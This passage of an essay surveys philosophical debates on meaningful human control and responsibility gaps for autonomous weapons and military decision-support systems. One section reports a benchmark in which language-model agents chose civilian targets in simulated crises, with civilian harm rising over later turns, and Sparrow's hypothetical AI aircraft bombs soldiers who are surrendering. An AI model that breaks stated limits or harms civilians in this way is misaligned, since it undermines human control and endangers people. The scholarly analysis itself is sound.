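Wood's disagreement with the tracking condition is also narrower than he suggests. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the condition to the whole arrangement of people, machine and surroundings, so a simple weapon might satisfy it in a stretch of sea where only enemy warships sail. Keeping the weapon there serves the same purpose as giving the car its own lane. They would disagree with Wood about a weapon that cannot respond when a new reason not to attack arises after launch. Wood considers that weapon still under control, but the tracking condition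 implies that in this respect it is not.

He also contrasts two ways people relate to software. A *will-extending system* helps a person carry out a course of action she has chosen, while a *will-offloading system* leads her to hand over the choice. Wood's leading example of the second kind is decision support. On this view, a person in the loop can have less control than a person off it. The user of an autonomous weapon has to think about targets, bystanders and limits beforehand, since she will have no chance later, but the user of a decision-support system sees the machine's answer first and may simply go along with it.

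Wood considers the objection that setting the parameters of a decision-support system is much the same as setting the parameters of a weapon. He replies that the two differ in kind, because with a weapon the human who plans the engagement plainly makes the real decision. This seems to overlook how much both systems depend on their users. An officer in a hurry can release a weapon on its default settings, and an officer using decision support can form her own view of a target before she reads the recommendation. Wood also says that design and training affect how people use decision support. If so, the difference lies in how people use the software, and an armed force would need some evidence that the users of its autonomous weapons had actually thought through their decisions.

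### A directive prepared in advance

One form of evidence would be the "advance control directive" that Devitt (2023) proposes in *Meaningful Human Command*, a document in which a commander authorises the future behaviour of a system she will not be able to supervise.

Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, is concerned mainly with time. Missile countermeasures work too fast for a person to follow, and a swarm does too many things at once. An underwater vehicle that crosses an ocean at a few knots is so slow that its supervisor's attention drifts. Training can speed up some reactions, but not careful deliberation, so Devitt would have people deliberate before the mission.

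Devitt's model is the advance care directive, which patients began to use in the 1970s to refuse treatments such as tube feeding for when they could no longer speak for themselves. She sees it as a legal precedent for holding a person responsible for a decision that others act on later, even when the consequences include death. In medicine, a directive carries less weight if the patient discussed it only once, and misleading information can undermine it. Similarly, she holds that a commander who was given only part of the facts did not decide freely enough to be morally responsible.

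Preparation starts with a team that includes the commander, lawyers, engineers, decision scientists and experts in simulation and operations. They build a digital model of the battlespace and run the system in it. They slow the simulation down for fast systems so that the commander can work through each decision, and speed it up for slow ones so that she can see months of behaviour in one sitting. The team also varies the conditions. Devitt describes a war-game tool, still under development, that corrupts sensor readings and delays messages, and suggests that similar tools could expose risks before a mission.

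The commander uses these rehearsals to work out which actions to authorise, what should trigger them, and what the system must never do. She also has to consider omissions. For example, should an autonomous vessel help a stranded boat full of her country's citizens if doing so would give away its position?

The directive itself would contain:

1. a description of the system, including its sensors, range and weaknesses
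2. the terrain, weather and other conditions that its use requires
3. the authorised types of mission and their parameters
4. the legal obligations and other rules that apply
5. the commander's goals, values and attitude to risk
6. the lines of responsibility, which separate functions designed by the manufacturer from behaviour authorised by the commander
7. safety procedures
8. plans for recovering a damaged system
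9. the records that the system must keep for review

During the mission, the system compares its sensor data with the scenarios in the directive, carries out the authorised actions and records what happens. It sends the record to the commander when communications resume. After an incident, lawyers can check the directive as well as the conduct, and the team uses what it learns to plan the next operation.

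Under the fifth item, a directive can include value trade-offs, perhaps even the numerical weights from the previous section, but only within limits. The sixth addresses the case in which the programmers and the commander each thought the other had understood the problem. Rehearsal would help more than the paperwork here, because it could give the commander the technical understanding that the tracing condition requires of at least one person. Devitt suggests that the commander's superiors could rely on a summary while accepting ultimate responsibility for deployment, but this risks giving the most responsibility to the people who understand the system least.

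Devitt reports much evidence that advance care directives, the medical precedent for this approach, fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because illnesses change quickly and few conversations cover what actually happens. She thinks armed forces should take this evidence seriously, but argues that autonomous systems are easier to limit than humans and cannot deviate from what people have authorised.

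A deeper difference is that a patient's directive has authority because it concerns her own body, while a commander's directive concerns the bodies of other people, who have agreed to nothing. Devitt points out that commanders also take risks, including legal responsibility and lasting moral distress, but bearing a risk does not give anyone the right to impose one on others. So the comparison supports a procedure for making careful decisions in advance, but the attack itself needs a separate justification. This is consistent with Devitt's conclusion that if the use of an autonomous weapon is justified in a particular case, it should have a directive.

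### Whether systems keep to their limits

Limits preserve responsibility only if the machine stays within them. That is a reasonable assumption when a fuel tank or timer enforces the limit, but less so when software has to work out whether the limit applies. An order not to attack civilian objects depends on recognising them, and Devitt warns that software may identify cardboard cut-outs as an enemy truck with 95 per cent confidence.

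Language models are an even harder case because people usually give them limits in words. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's LLaMA 3.1. The models acted as agents in 90 simulated crises set in three regions of the world, choosing what to do over many turns. Drinkall counted how often they selected civilian or dual-use targets and used a simulated casualty value to measure how much civilian harm they tolerated.

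All three models selected civilian targets, in breach of the legal rule that attackers must distinguish civilian objects from military ones. The breach rates ranged from 16.7 to 66.7 per cent. LLaMA 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, and Gemini 2.5 chose 0.90. The average casualty value also rose, from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones.

These were off-the-shelf models that newer ones have since overtaken, and Drinkall does not claim that the results predict how military versions would behave. The models did not control weapons. The benchmark tests what they choose in a crisis, which is closer to decision support, so it is only indirect evidence about whether a system would obey a directive like Devitt's. But the increase over time is worrying for anyone who would approve a system after a short rehearsal, since the system may behave worse late in a crisis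 than it did in anything the commander saw.

None of this refutes Wood, who has in mind weapons that carry out narrow programs. It does suggest that limits give more control when they don't depend on the model's interpretation. A separate program could delete every protected site from the list before the model sees it, for example, and the model could not then select one. (The list could still be wrong.)

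Drinkall also concludes that choosing a model means choosing how much legal and moral risk to accept. LLaMA 3.1 selected almost four times as many civilian strikes as Gemini 2.5. If an official picks the model on price, and the commander then writes a directive for it without knowing about this difference, the official may have more influence than the commander over how many civilians die.

### Accepting responsibility before the mission

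Even good limits leave some harms that nobody foresaw. Several writers propose that a person should agree beforehand to answer for those as well.

The most modest version is the "responsibility advisor" that Ronald Arkin, Alan Wagner and Brittany Duncan described in 2009, which has operators record their acceptance of responsibility before a mission. *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (Champagne and Tonkens, 2013) describes the advisor as a component of the robot that sets out the commander's responsibilities and choices when she deploys a system capable of killing. It can also include the reasons for using or withholding lethal force on that mission.

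An operator who has gone through this cannot easily claim later that nobody told her what she was authorising. But the record proves only that she accepted, and people often accept things on screens without reading them. Devitt shares this concern when she criticises ethical decisions reduced to ticking boxes. The record would be better evidence of understanding if the advisor required the operator to predict correctly what the weapon would do in two or three situations before she could continue.

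Champagne and Tonkens think Arkin's proposal avoids the hard problem, because it keeps humans responsible by leaving the robot little freedom. They are interested in robots that could choose their own ends and disobey their programming. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that nobody could fairly be held responsible for what such robots do. Champagne and Tonkens admit that these robots are speculative, and say that people can be held responsible for all the military robots that existed when they wrote.

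Their solution is "blank check" responsibility, in which someone of high enough military or political standing accepts responsibility for everything the robots do, even if this agreement is her only connection to their acts. Champagne and Tonkens compare this to language, where the word "chair" refers to chairs only because people have agreed that it does. They acknowledge that blaming someone without any causal link usually means scapegoating her, but argue that her informed consent makes it fair in this case. The office brings prestige, and in exchange its holder gives up some of her freedom, since a machine will partly determine her future. They do not endorse using the robots, but argue that if a state does use them, someone can willingly and publicly accept responsibility.

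Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard made a related proposal in 2022, with stricter conditions. Chomanski (2023) describes it in detail in *A Moral Bind?*. Designers, developers and users take responsibility for what they intend a weapon to do. They also accept responsibility for anything unpredictable it does, knowing that this may happen. Taddeo and Blanchard call this a "moral gambit". The responsibility must fall on individuals who played a key part, so a remote official's signature would not be enough. The system must be interpretable, and the people making the decision must understand it. They must also show that its use is necessary and that the benefits justify the risks. Afterwards, there must be audits, a process for finding mistakes, and redress for them.

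Taddeo and Blanchard limit the gambit to non-lethal uses, so anyone who extends it to lethal uses has to defend a stronger claim than theirs.

Chomanski's objection is about institutions. He imagines an official called Jay who takes the gambit, after which the weapon unpredictably causes serious damage. If Jay is morally responsible, Chomanski argues, he should normally face some adverse consequence, such as legal, professional or reputational harm. Otherwise, accepting responsibility neither addresses the damage already done nor encourages anyone to be careful in future. Armed forces have a poor record of imposing such consequences. In August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon called it a tragic mistake and, on the advice of two senior commanders, punished nobody. Chomanski also cites a 2014 Amnesty International report on civilian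 deaths in Afghanistan, which found that American military justice relied heavily on soldiers' own accounts and let commanders block prosecutions.

In the Pentagon's defence, its investigation found no violation of the law, and leaving an honest mistake unpunished is not necessarily lenient. But this defence weakens the gambit, because Jay has agreed to answer for harms he could not have predicted and so cannot plead an honest mistake. An armed force that does not punish officers who misread what they were looking at would have to treat Jay more harshly than it treats them, and it is hard to believe that it would.

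Chomanski then supposes that he is wrong and that the institutions do enforce acceptance of responsibility. In that case he expects officials to become too cautious, because they will be blamed for harm a weapon does but rarely for harm it would have prevented. He compares them with officials at the American drug regulator. Henry Miller, who worked there in the early 1980s, recalled that his team was ready to approve a new form of insulin after four months, when reviews averaged more than two and a half years. His supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign, because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong. An officer might likewise refuse to release a weapon that would have saved lives.

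Chomanski concedes that armies differ from drug regulators, and officers may tolerate more risk. Some extra caution might also be welcome when the alternative to a doubtful weapon is no attack. Such caution is more dangerous when the alternative is a less accurate attack. An inquiry would therefore have to compare what the weapon did with what the other options would probably have done, and make the same kind of comparison when officers declined to use it.

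Chomanski does not want to abandon the gambit. He notes that it may still affect Jay's conscience, and that outsiders can blame Jay even if his superiors do not. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) also focuses on institutions. It argues that any accountability gap results from their deliberate or negligent choices and is not inherent in the technology. If that is right, recording who accepted responsibility is easier than getting institutions to hold that person to it.

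### Liable or blameworthy

Even if an armed force enforced the agreement and Jay had to answer for the damage, he might not deserve blame. Someone who guarantees a friend's rent has to pay if the friend doesn't, but the landlord has no reason to think the guarantor behaved badly. A blank cheque seems to create the same kind of obligation. It creates accountability or liability, in that an inquiry can question the signatory, the bereaved can confront her, and she may lose her post.

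Accepting responsibility in advance does not make a person blameworthy. Suppose a colonel recklessly chooses the weapon, the area and the hour, and a retired general signs for whatever happens. If blame followed the signature, the colonel would be cleared and the general would be guilty of a decision he had no part in. An armed force could then keep its officers blameless by paying volunteers to sign. Champagne and Tonkens could reply that such signatures are meant only for cases in which nobody else is to blame. But if nobody did anything wrong, the signature only settles who will answer for the result and doesn't make the general blameworthy.

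The argument for blame is stronger when the person who accepts responsibility also makes the decision, as in the moral gambit. On Fischer and Ravizza's theory, a process is a person's own partly because she has taken responsibility for it, as the woman who tossed the coin did. An officer takes responsibility in this sense when she releases a weapon knowing that it is unpredictable and that others will hold her to account. She cannot then claim that she didn't know it might behave unexpectedly.

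Whether she deserves blame still depends on the risk she took. If the risk was reckless, she was blameworthy when she released the weapon, whether or not she had signed to accept responsibility. If the risk was reasonable and people died because of a fault that no test would have found, accepting responsibility makes her answerable for their deaths but does not make her decision wrong.

An officer's promise to accept responsibility may create new duties, such as preserving the logs and telling the families what happened, and she would be to blame for breaking those. She must also make the promise freely. If refusing to sign would end her career, or if her unit is under attack and has no other weapon, her consent counts for much less, and consent is what distinguishes the arrangement from scapegoating.

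## The case that no one is fully responsible

Some philosophers think that machines will often cause deaths for which nobody is to blame, and Robert Sparrow thinks this makes certain machines wrong to use. The argument concerns hard cases, in which a machine does harm even though nobody acted maliciously or carelessly. It excludes cases such as an engineer programming a weapon to attack civilians, which *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS* (Oimann 2023), a survey of the debate on lethal autonomous weapons systems, calls easy cases.

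### Machines that learn

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias was the first to use that term for autonomous machines. He starts with how people ordinarily divide responsibility for a machine. The manufacturer tells the operator in the manual what the machine will do, and this passes control to her. If she burns her house down with a candle, she is responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects candles to explode. Sometimes neither is at fault. For example, a technician steering a vehicle on Mars by radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive may lose it down a hole in a sandstorm. People treat this as an accident and share the cost.

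Matthias then imagines that the vehicle's software learns. The vehicle films the ground it crosses, records how difficult the crossing was, and steers around similar ground in future. One day it drives into a hole without a command from the technician. The programmer can say that the method was sound and that the vehicle acted on facts it collected only after landing. No one could have learned from a manual what the vehicle would do, so neither the technician nor the programmer had the control that responsibility requires.

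According to Matthias, programmers have gradually lost this control. Someone who writes every line of a program can find an error and correct it. In a neural network, what the machine has learned is spread over many numerical connection strengths, and people can discover it only by testing. With reinforcement learning, a machine keeps learning by trial and error while it works, so even earlier test results go out of date, and it has to make mistakes to improve. Some machines also act where their makers cannot see or stop them. Matthias's examples include missile targeting systems. He does not think society can realistically give up such machines, because simpler programs cannot do their work.

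The argument that no one is fully responsible is most convincing for machines that keep learning in the field. An armed force can prevent this learning by freezing the software before deployment, and it can test the version it will use, although no set of tests covers every situation.

Matthias also sets a high standard for prediction. In a footnote, he says it is no help to know that 97 per cent of lifts run within 1 per cent of their best performance, because this does not guarantee that a given lift won't fail. But we often hold people responsible when they knew only the probability of harm. A surgeon who performs a needless operation, knowing that it kills 3 patients in 100, cannot excuse herself by saying she didn't know this patient would die. An officer who knows a weapon's error rate is in a similar position. Matthias shows that nobody chose or foresaw the particular error, but someone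 may still be to blame for taking the risk.

### Programmer, officer and machine

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft, controlled by an advanced artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned. The machine had reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, but they don't justify the killing. A human who did this would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow asks whom a court should try when a machine does it.

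He first argues against blaming the programmer. If the manufacturer warned the buyer that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, the buyer accepted that risk. More importantly, a machine that learns and forms its own aims will make choices its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

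Armed forces prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, and Sparrow agrees with them about existing weapons. An officer who orders an artillery barrage knows that some shells may land off target, and is responsible for the decision to fire. But Sparrow thinks artillery is no longer a good comparison once a weapon really chooses its own targets. The officer's orders then influence what the weapon does but don't determine it, so punishing her would be unfair.

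The remaining candidate is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that a being can be responsible only if people can punish it, and that punishment requires suffering of a kind that moves others. People would have to feel that a court had seriously wronged a robot if it punished the robot by mistake. He doesn't believe machines will ever meet this condition. If they did, they would be persons, and sending them to war in place of soldiers would still put persons at risk. Oimann reports Daniel Tigard's suggestion that people could sanction a machine by restricting its tasks or rewriting its code. But this is much like taking a car off the road to fix its brakes, which nobody calls punishment.

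Sparrow uses a comparison with child soldiers to argue that a machine could be too independent for its commander to be responsible for it, yet not independent enough to be responsible itself. A child soldier decides whom to shoot, so his commander doesn't control him as he controls a rifle, but the child doesn't understand enough to deserve punishment. A child sent to assassinate a particular person may be more likely to kill the right one than a bomb dropped from a great height, so the problem isn't that children are unreliable. Without this comparison, one could treat an autonomous weapon as one more inaccurate weapon and hold the officer responsible in the usual way.

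Sparrow's conclusion that using such weapons is wrong also depends on the premise that a war is fought justly only if people can justly hold someone responsible for the deaths in it. He argues that killing people when nobody can answer for it treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. In practice, courts also cannot prosecute war crimes without someone to charge. Himmelreich (2019) connects this premise with the just-war theorist Michael Walzer, who thought there could be no justice in war without "responsible men and women". Sparrow accepts that no one is responsible for some accidents, but he objects to weapons that typically leave no one responsible. He thinks this is part of what is wrong with anti-personnel mines.

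### What carries over to decision support

The just-war premise applies to every death in war. Sparrow's arguments about programmers and machines also apply to advisory software that is sufficiently independent. His argument about the officer does not apply to decision support, because the officer still picks the target herself. Sparrow accepts that requiring human approval avoids the problem in the short to medium term, but he expects armed forces to abandon the requirement eventually, as combat becomes too fast for people and enemies attack the communication links.

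Sparrow also describes a version of the problem that human approval does not remove. Software interprets radar data and shows a fighter pilot icons that mark other aircraft as friends or enemies. Sparrow asks whether we can still hold the pilot responsible if a wrong icon leads him to shoot down a friendly aircraft. The pilot had control, since he could have held his fire, but he did not know the aircraft was friendly.

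Matthias gives a similar case from medicine, a system meant to diagnose lung cancer in rural areas that have no experienced pathologist. An expert can't check every diagnosis, because the system is needed only where no expert is available. A targeting system that analyses more data than its users can read raises the same difficulty.

The argument justifies a more limited conclusion about decision support. A person who approves a mistaken recommendation may be blameless if she had no way to check it and good reason to trust it. Human advisers make mistakes too, but an analyst who was careless or lied would be to blame. Replacing the analyst with software leaves one fewer person who could be at fault.

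### Blame for releasing the weapon

A natural reply is that an officer who releases a weapon she knows to be unpredictable is to blame for doing so. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, use this reply against the comparison between such weapons and child soldiers. They think Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in central Africa, is plainly responsible for the killings those children carried out. Adults who give children weapons are negligent, much like someone who lets a learner driver drive off alone.

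Simpson and Müller accept that responsibility gaps exist elsewhere. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys in Britain abducted and killed a toddler, James Bulger. If their parents could not reasonably have foreseen the killing, nobody was fully responsible for it. The case differs from that of autonomous weapons because no adult had armed the boys or sent them to kill anyone.

The reply works whenever releasing the weapon was wrong. It works less clearly when an officer releases the weapon after thorough testing and with good evidence that it makes fewer mistakes than her soldiers do. She doesn't seem negligent, yet the weapon might still bomb soldiers who are surrendering.

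Himmelreich denies a different premise, that commanders have no control over whether autonomous weapons inflict harm. He also partly defends a broader claim, that holding command can itself make a superior morally responsible. His denial of the premise is plausible because an officer who doesn't pick the target may still decide whether to release the weapon, where to send it and when to call it back. Those decisions give her a good deal of control over whether anyone dies.

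Sparrow's position also has an awkward consequence for successful attacks. Suppose an officer sends an autonomous weapon to destroy tanks, and it finds and destroys one. If the weapon's choice of target means she isn't responsible when it bombs surrendering soldiers, it should also mean she isn't responsible for the tank crew's deaths. Hardly anyone would accept that, since she intended those deaths.

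Even so, blame requires knowledge as well as command. Oimann points out that a commander trains her own soldiers, whereas other people largely determine how an autonomous weapon behaves.

If the officer is to blame for taking the risk, is she also to blame for the deaths? Suppose two officers recklessly release identical weapons, each with a 1 in 50 chance of attacking people who are surrendering, and only the first officer's weapon does so. The officers made the same choice with the same information, so if blame depends only on what they controlled and knew, they are equally to blame. But many people would blame the first officer more, just as they condemn a drunk driver who kills someone more than one who gets home safely. Philosophers call this the problem of moral luck.

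If the officers are equally to blame, the first officer has more to explain and repair because of the deaths, but she is no guiltier. Someone is then to blame for the risk, but no one bears further blame for the deaths. A defender of Sparrow could call this a responsibility gap, but the same is true when the wind carries an artillery shell off target, and Sparrow does not think artillery is wrong to use. Sparrow would have to show that a machine's choice separates the officer from the deaths in a way that the wind doesn't.

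If armed forces release the weapon 200 times, with an independent 2 per cent chance each time that it attacks surrendering soldiers, the chance of at least one such attack is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98 per cent. Each officer can say that her own release would probably have been harmless, but the headquarters that authorised all 200 could be almost certain that some surrendering soldiers would die, even though it could not know which ones. If it had a safer way to fight, it is to blame for accepting deaths that were almost certain, and not only for taking a risk. So a gap in responsibility that appears when an inquiry looks only at the officer may close when it also looks at whoever adopted the weapon.

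### Whether the machine decides anything

Michael Robillard's *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2018) argues that it is incoherent to say a weapon could make genuine decisions without being responsible for them. In his view, the weapon is either a genuine agent or a social institution in physical form, whose "decisions" are really those of the people behind it. The essay *The 'Killer Robots' Are Us* similarly warns that the language of campaigns against these weapons risks placing moral responsibility on "sophisticated tools".

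Sparrow can answer the charge of incoherence with the child soldier, who makes real decisions without being fully responsible for them. But existing weapons may not resemble that child. Oimann describes a United Nations report that the Kargu-2, a drone that classifies objects using machine learning, may have hunted down retreating soldiers in Libya with no data link to its operator. This is uncomfortably close to Sparrow's example, but nothing in the description suggests that the drone had aims of its own. Simpson and Müller conjecture that a machine enters the troublesome middle ground between ordinary weapon and fully responsible agent when it can decide on its own ends. By that test, the Kargu-2 is still an ordinary weapon, and Sparrow's argument applies mainly to machines that armed forces do not yet have.

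Matthias's argument assumes much less, only that a machine's makers and users cannot predict its behaviour. Robillard's claim does not refute it, because even if a weapon's decisions are really those of the people who built it, each of them may have known too little about how it would behave to deserve blame for a particular strike.

Recent work deals mostly with this more ordinary kind of machine. In 2026, Wood defended human control over weapons that carry out narrow programs, and *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* attributed any gap in responsibility to institutions. Carroll accepted that same year that nobody may be at fault, but the software in his example has no will of its own.

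### Accepting a gap

Other writers accept that there will be gaps and ask what follows. In 2016 the philosopher John Danaher described what he called a retribution gap. As Oimann explains, he starts from evidence that people tend to look for someone to punish after a morally harmful outcome. He argues that as robots cause more of the harm, more of these people will find nobody who deserves punishment. Oimann uses this to argue that proposals such as Champagne and Tonkens's blank cheque may settle who pays for the harm but cannot satisfy the victims' resentment.

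A wish to punish someone is not a reason to do it. Relatives sometimes want a doctor punished when a patient has died despite excellent care, and the right response is to explain what happened. Danaher's point is more useful as a warning about where people may direct their anger. They could blame the operator whose name is in the log, simply because investigators can find him, or they could blame the machine. Oimann cites psychological research suggesting that people assign more moral responsibility to a robot the more autonomous it is, which could help an official who bought a bad robot avoid blame.

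Simpson and Müller use the example of a bridge to explain why they think a gap in responsibility can be tolerable. Engineers design the bridge to carry vehicles of up to 5 tons. If it collapses under a 7-ton truck, the driver is responsible. If it collapses because the builders put too much sand in the concrete, the builders are responsible. But if it collapses after rain so heavy that it comes only once in 300 years, nobody is to blame, because making the bridge strong enough to withstand such rain would have been a poor use of resources. Simpson and Müller call the required degree of reliability the "tolerance level".

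They propose that public authorities set such a level for autonomous weapons, that engineers be required to meet it, and that commanders be required to use the weapons only in the conditions it was set for. If the level allowed, say, one attack on a non-combatant for every 100 on combatants, some civilians would die even though everyone had done their duty. Someone might still owe compensation, as a drug company may when a worthwhile medicine has a rare side effect.

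Enemy civilians could object that they face a new danger so that the other side's soldiers can be safe. Simpson and Müller reply that the civilians were already in danger from those soldiers. Simpson and Müller require that the civilians' risk of unjust death from a force that includes robots be lower than from an all-human force, and as low as is technologically feasible.

They also use a population of 20 million to show that the distribution of risk matters. The first three rows below come from the philosopher James Lenman, and the last is their own.

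| Policy | Risk of death for each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people; 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Policy F causes fewer deaths than E but seems unfair, because it makes a million people five times as likely to die in order to benefit everyone else. Policy G is also unequal, but it leaves nobody worse off than before. Simpson and Müller compare autonomous weapons to G, because one side's soldiers escape the risk altogether and the other side's civilians face less of it than before.

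This comparison treats the enemy's civilians as one group with one level of risk. Simpson and Müller suggest that robots could hunt the pickup trucks with mounted guns that fighters used in Syria. Suppose that human troops expose each of 100,000 civilians to a 1 in 1,000 risk of death, and that robots raise the risk to 1 in 100 for the 2,000 who drive pickups but halve it for everyone else. Expected deaths fall from 100 to 69, but the drivers' risk increases tenfold, so for them this is policy F. By Simpson and Müller's own reasoning, the weapon would have to be acceptable to the drivers too, so a regulator would need figures for every group that the software might mistake for fighters.

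Safer weapons may also make governments more willing to fight. If the risk to civilians in each operation halves but there are three times as many operations, the total risk to civilians rises by 50 percent. Simpson and Müller acknowledge this concern and say that their two conditions are necessary but not sufficient.

Sparrow could reply that lower risk does not tell the relatives of those killed who was responsible. Simpson and Müller expect people to stop finding death by robot disrespectful as robots become familiar, as happened with artillery. Familiarity may lessen the horror people feel, but relatives would still want to know who was responsible. A tolerance level gives them part of the answer, because an official could say who set it, what evidence supported it, and how many deaths it allowed for.

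Danaher went further in 2022, arguing in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that people sometimes have reason to welcome a responsibility gap. In a tragic choice, every option seems to wrong somebody. A commander might have to either shell a village or abandon a trapped platoon, and feel guilty for the rest of her life even if she chose well. Danaher thinks that handing some tragic choices to machines can relieve people of a real moral burden, and that it is sometimes better to leave the resulting gap open.

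This is almost the opposite of what DeWees and colleagues want. If the commander writes down how many villagers' lives she would give up to save a soldier's, she has already made the tragic choice, and the machine only does the arithmetic. To get the relief Danaher describes, she would have to leave the trade-off to the machine as well.

But the burden isn't hers alone to give up, because the villagers have a claim that someone should take their deaths seriously and be able to say why they died. A doctor who has to choose between two patients owes both of them that much, however painful the choice. Delegation also may not relieve the commander for long. If she knows that the machine shells the village in one out of three such cases, letting it decide is a choice about the villagers' lives. And a commander who dreads the decision may search harder for a third option, such as a way to get the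 platoon out. The state could lighten her burden and still keep someone responsible by having the legislature set the weights, as Elands and colleagues propose. The legislators would then have to defend them.

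## The case for sharing responsibility among commanders, developers and states

Sparrow considered the programmer, the officer and the machine one at a time, and found a reason to excuse each. Some writers think it is a mistake to judge them separately. Many people bring about a strike together, so testing each of them alone for full responsibility will tend to excuse them all. These writers ask what each person contributed, who should have assigned the duties, and what the state owes when everyone carried out their duties.

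### Decisions along the chain of command

In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) of TNO argue that military command has no single moral decision-maker. They define a moral decision as one that affects human values, such as physical integrity, privacy or freedom, even if the effect comes several steps later. Choosing not to act, or leaving the decision to someone else, is also a moral decision. They cite an account that divides the process into 24 stages, from the political decision to go to war, through strategy and target selection, to the attack. The visible harm occurs in the last stages, which depend on all the earlier ones.

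On this definition, people who never see a target can make moral decisions about it. Software that labels contacts as friendly or hostile may have no weapon attached, but someone may later fire on a contact because of its label. Whoever chose how much evidence the software requires to label a contact hostile therefore helped decide whom the force attacks.

Control is also spread over time. A commander plans the mission, an officer briefs the soldiers, and the soldiers carry it out, each refining the earlier order or changing it in light of new information. People who decide early have more time to think but know less about the situation than those who decide later. Van Diggelen and colleagues propose settling as many moral questions as possible beforehand while leaving room for late corrections.

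Van Diggelen and colleagues warn against leaving a person with a task that nobody could perform. An operator without enough time or information becomes a scapegoat for faults in the design, a position known as a "moral crumple zone". They also admit that it can be hard to say who made a decision, and they leave experts to judge where carrying out a decision ends and making one begins. A guided torpedo carries out a choice that the crew made at launch. An unmanned vessel that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat has more freedom to interpret its orders. A naval mine that explodes when it recognises a type of ship by its sound is somewhere in between.

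### Acting together

A map of the chain shows where people made decisions, but not how those decisions together make them responsible for a death. The philosopher Seumas Miller (2025), writing in *Ethics and Information Technology*, tries to explain this with a theory of joint action. Roughly, people act jointly if they share an end, each has it only because the others do, and each intentionally does her part, correctly believing that together they will achieve it. Miller calls this shared end a collective end.

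His example begins with a soldier who reports that a man in the distance seems to be burying a bomb. A drone films the man from several angles, and the analysts in its crew study the images and correctly judge that he is a terrorist laying a bomb. The commander gives the order, and the operator fires. The analysts' knowledge and the operator's force make sense only together, because the operator would not have fired without the analysts' judgement, and the analysts would not have passed it on unless they expected someone to act on it.

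Miller holds each of them responsible for his own act and, jointly with the others, for the man's death. He assigns no separate responsibility to the group itself. An armed force's rules may still make only the commander answerable, and Miller asks whether that is adequate when so many others took part.

Miller argues that there would be no joint action if machines took both roles. The firing machine would depend on the analysing machine, but the analysing machine would work the same way whether or not anything fired. Neither machine could recognise a moral reason or suffer punishment, so neither could reduce the responsibility of the people around it.

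Those people have different parts:

- Politicians and commanders are responsible for deploying a weapon if they knew, or should have known, that it might behave unpredictably and do great harm.
- Commanders also connect the analysts' knowledge to the operator's use of force, and must see that the whole action achieves what it was meant to.
- Analysts owe the commander an independent judgement, and must resist relying too much on the software's choice of target.
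- Operators are responsible for firing even under orders, because they could refuse, and they ought to refuse an unlawful order.
- Designers and manufacturers share responsibility for bad outcomes if they had the same information about the risks.

The theory fits successful strikes better than mistaken ones. Suppose the man was a farmer digging a ditch. The crew's collective end was to kill him only if they knew he was laying a bomb. They did not achieve that end, so strictly speaking the definition no longer applies. They still caused his death by working together, and it would be odd if they shared responsibility only when they were right. But Miller distinguishes being responsible for something from being blameworthy for it, and how much blame each of them deserves now depends on who was careless.

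The idea of a joint end also fits designers poorly, so it explains the crew's responsibility better than the company's. An engineer who wrote image-recognition software for many customers need not share the crew's end of killing a bomb-layer. Miller includes designers because of what they knew about the weapon, which is the ordinary knowledge condition for blame.

Miller (2025), in *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)*, would prohibit weapons that leave people off the loop but would allow some that keep them on it. He imagines a warship under attack from many aircraft, with no civilians nearby. The crew cannot judge each aircraft separately but can stop the defences at any time, and is responsible if it fails to stop them when it should. In his harder case, a single attacker approaches close to civilians, and the crew can physically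 intervene but has no time for an informed judgement. Responsibility then rests with the commanders who jointly chose to deploy the weapon, and they would need to have considered this case beforehand.

### What people would agree to

Patrick Taylor Smith's *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2022) treats responsibility as a question of fairness. Miller starts with what people did together and asks institutions to assign duties accordingly. Smith thinks we should start with institutions in this case, and that a person is responsible when an institution fairly assigns responsibility to her.

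Smith gives three reasons for starting with institutions. First, the burden on individuals would otherwise be unreasonable. In his example, a drone is clearing a room before soldiers enter. In a split second it classifies a person there as a combatant, and it kills him. Its commander cannot easily interpret the radar and other sensors it uses, and it acts too fast for her to check whether it is right. Second, institutions shape what people are able to do. Soldiers who expect a drone to clear rooms will plan around it, much as people stopped memorising telephone numbers once their phones stored them. Third, some values depend on institutions, including trust in how a weapon was tested and the protection of civilians from soldiers' arbitrary power.

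Smith then separates the ways of holding someone to account. The company that designed a weapon might have to compensate the victims, while the commander who deployed it might lose her chance of promotion. Other people might face criminal liability, and still others public disapproval. Smith thus avoids asking whether the commander is simply "responsible or not".

Smith divides responsibility using the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", in which people choose rules without knowing which position they will occupy. Someone who knew she would run a defence company might exempt executives. If she might instead be a young lieutenant with a drone and a few seconds to decide, she would want the executives, the officials who wrote the training and the politicians who chose the war to share responsibility. But she would not excuse the lieutenant entirely, because she might be one of the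 others and have to answer for the lieutenant's choices.

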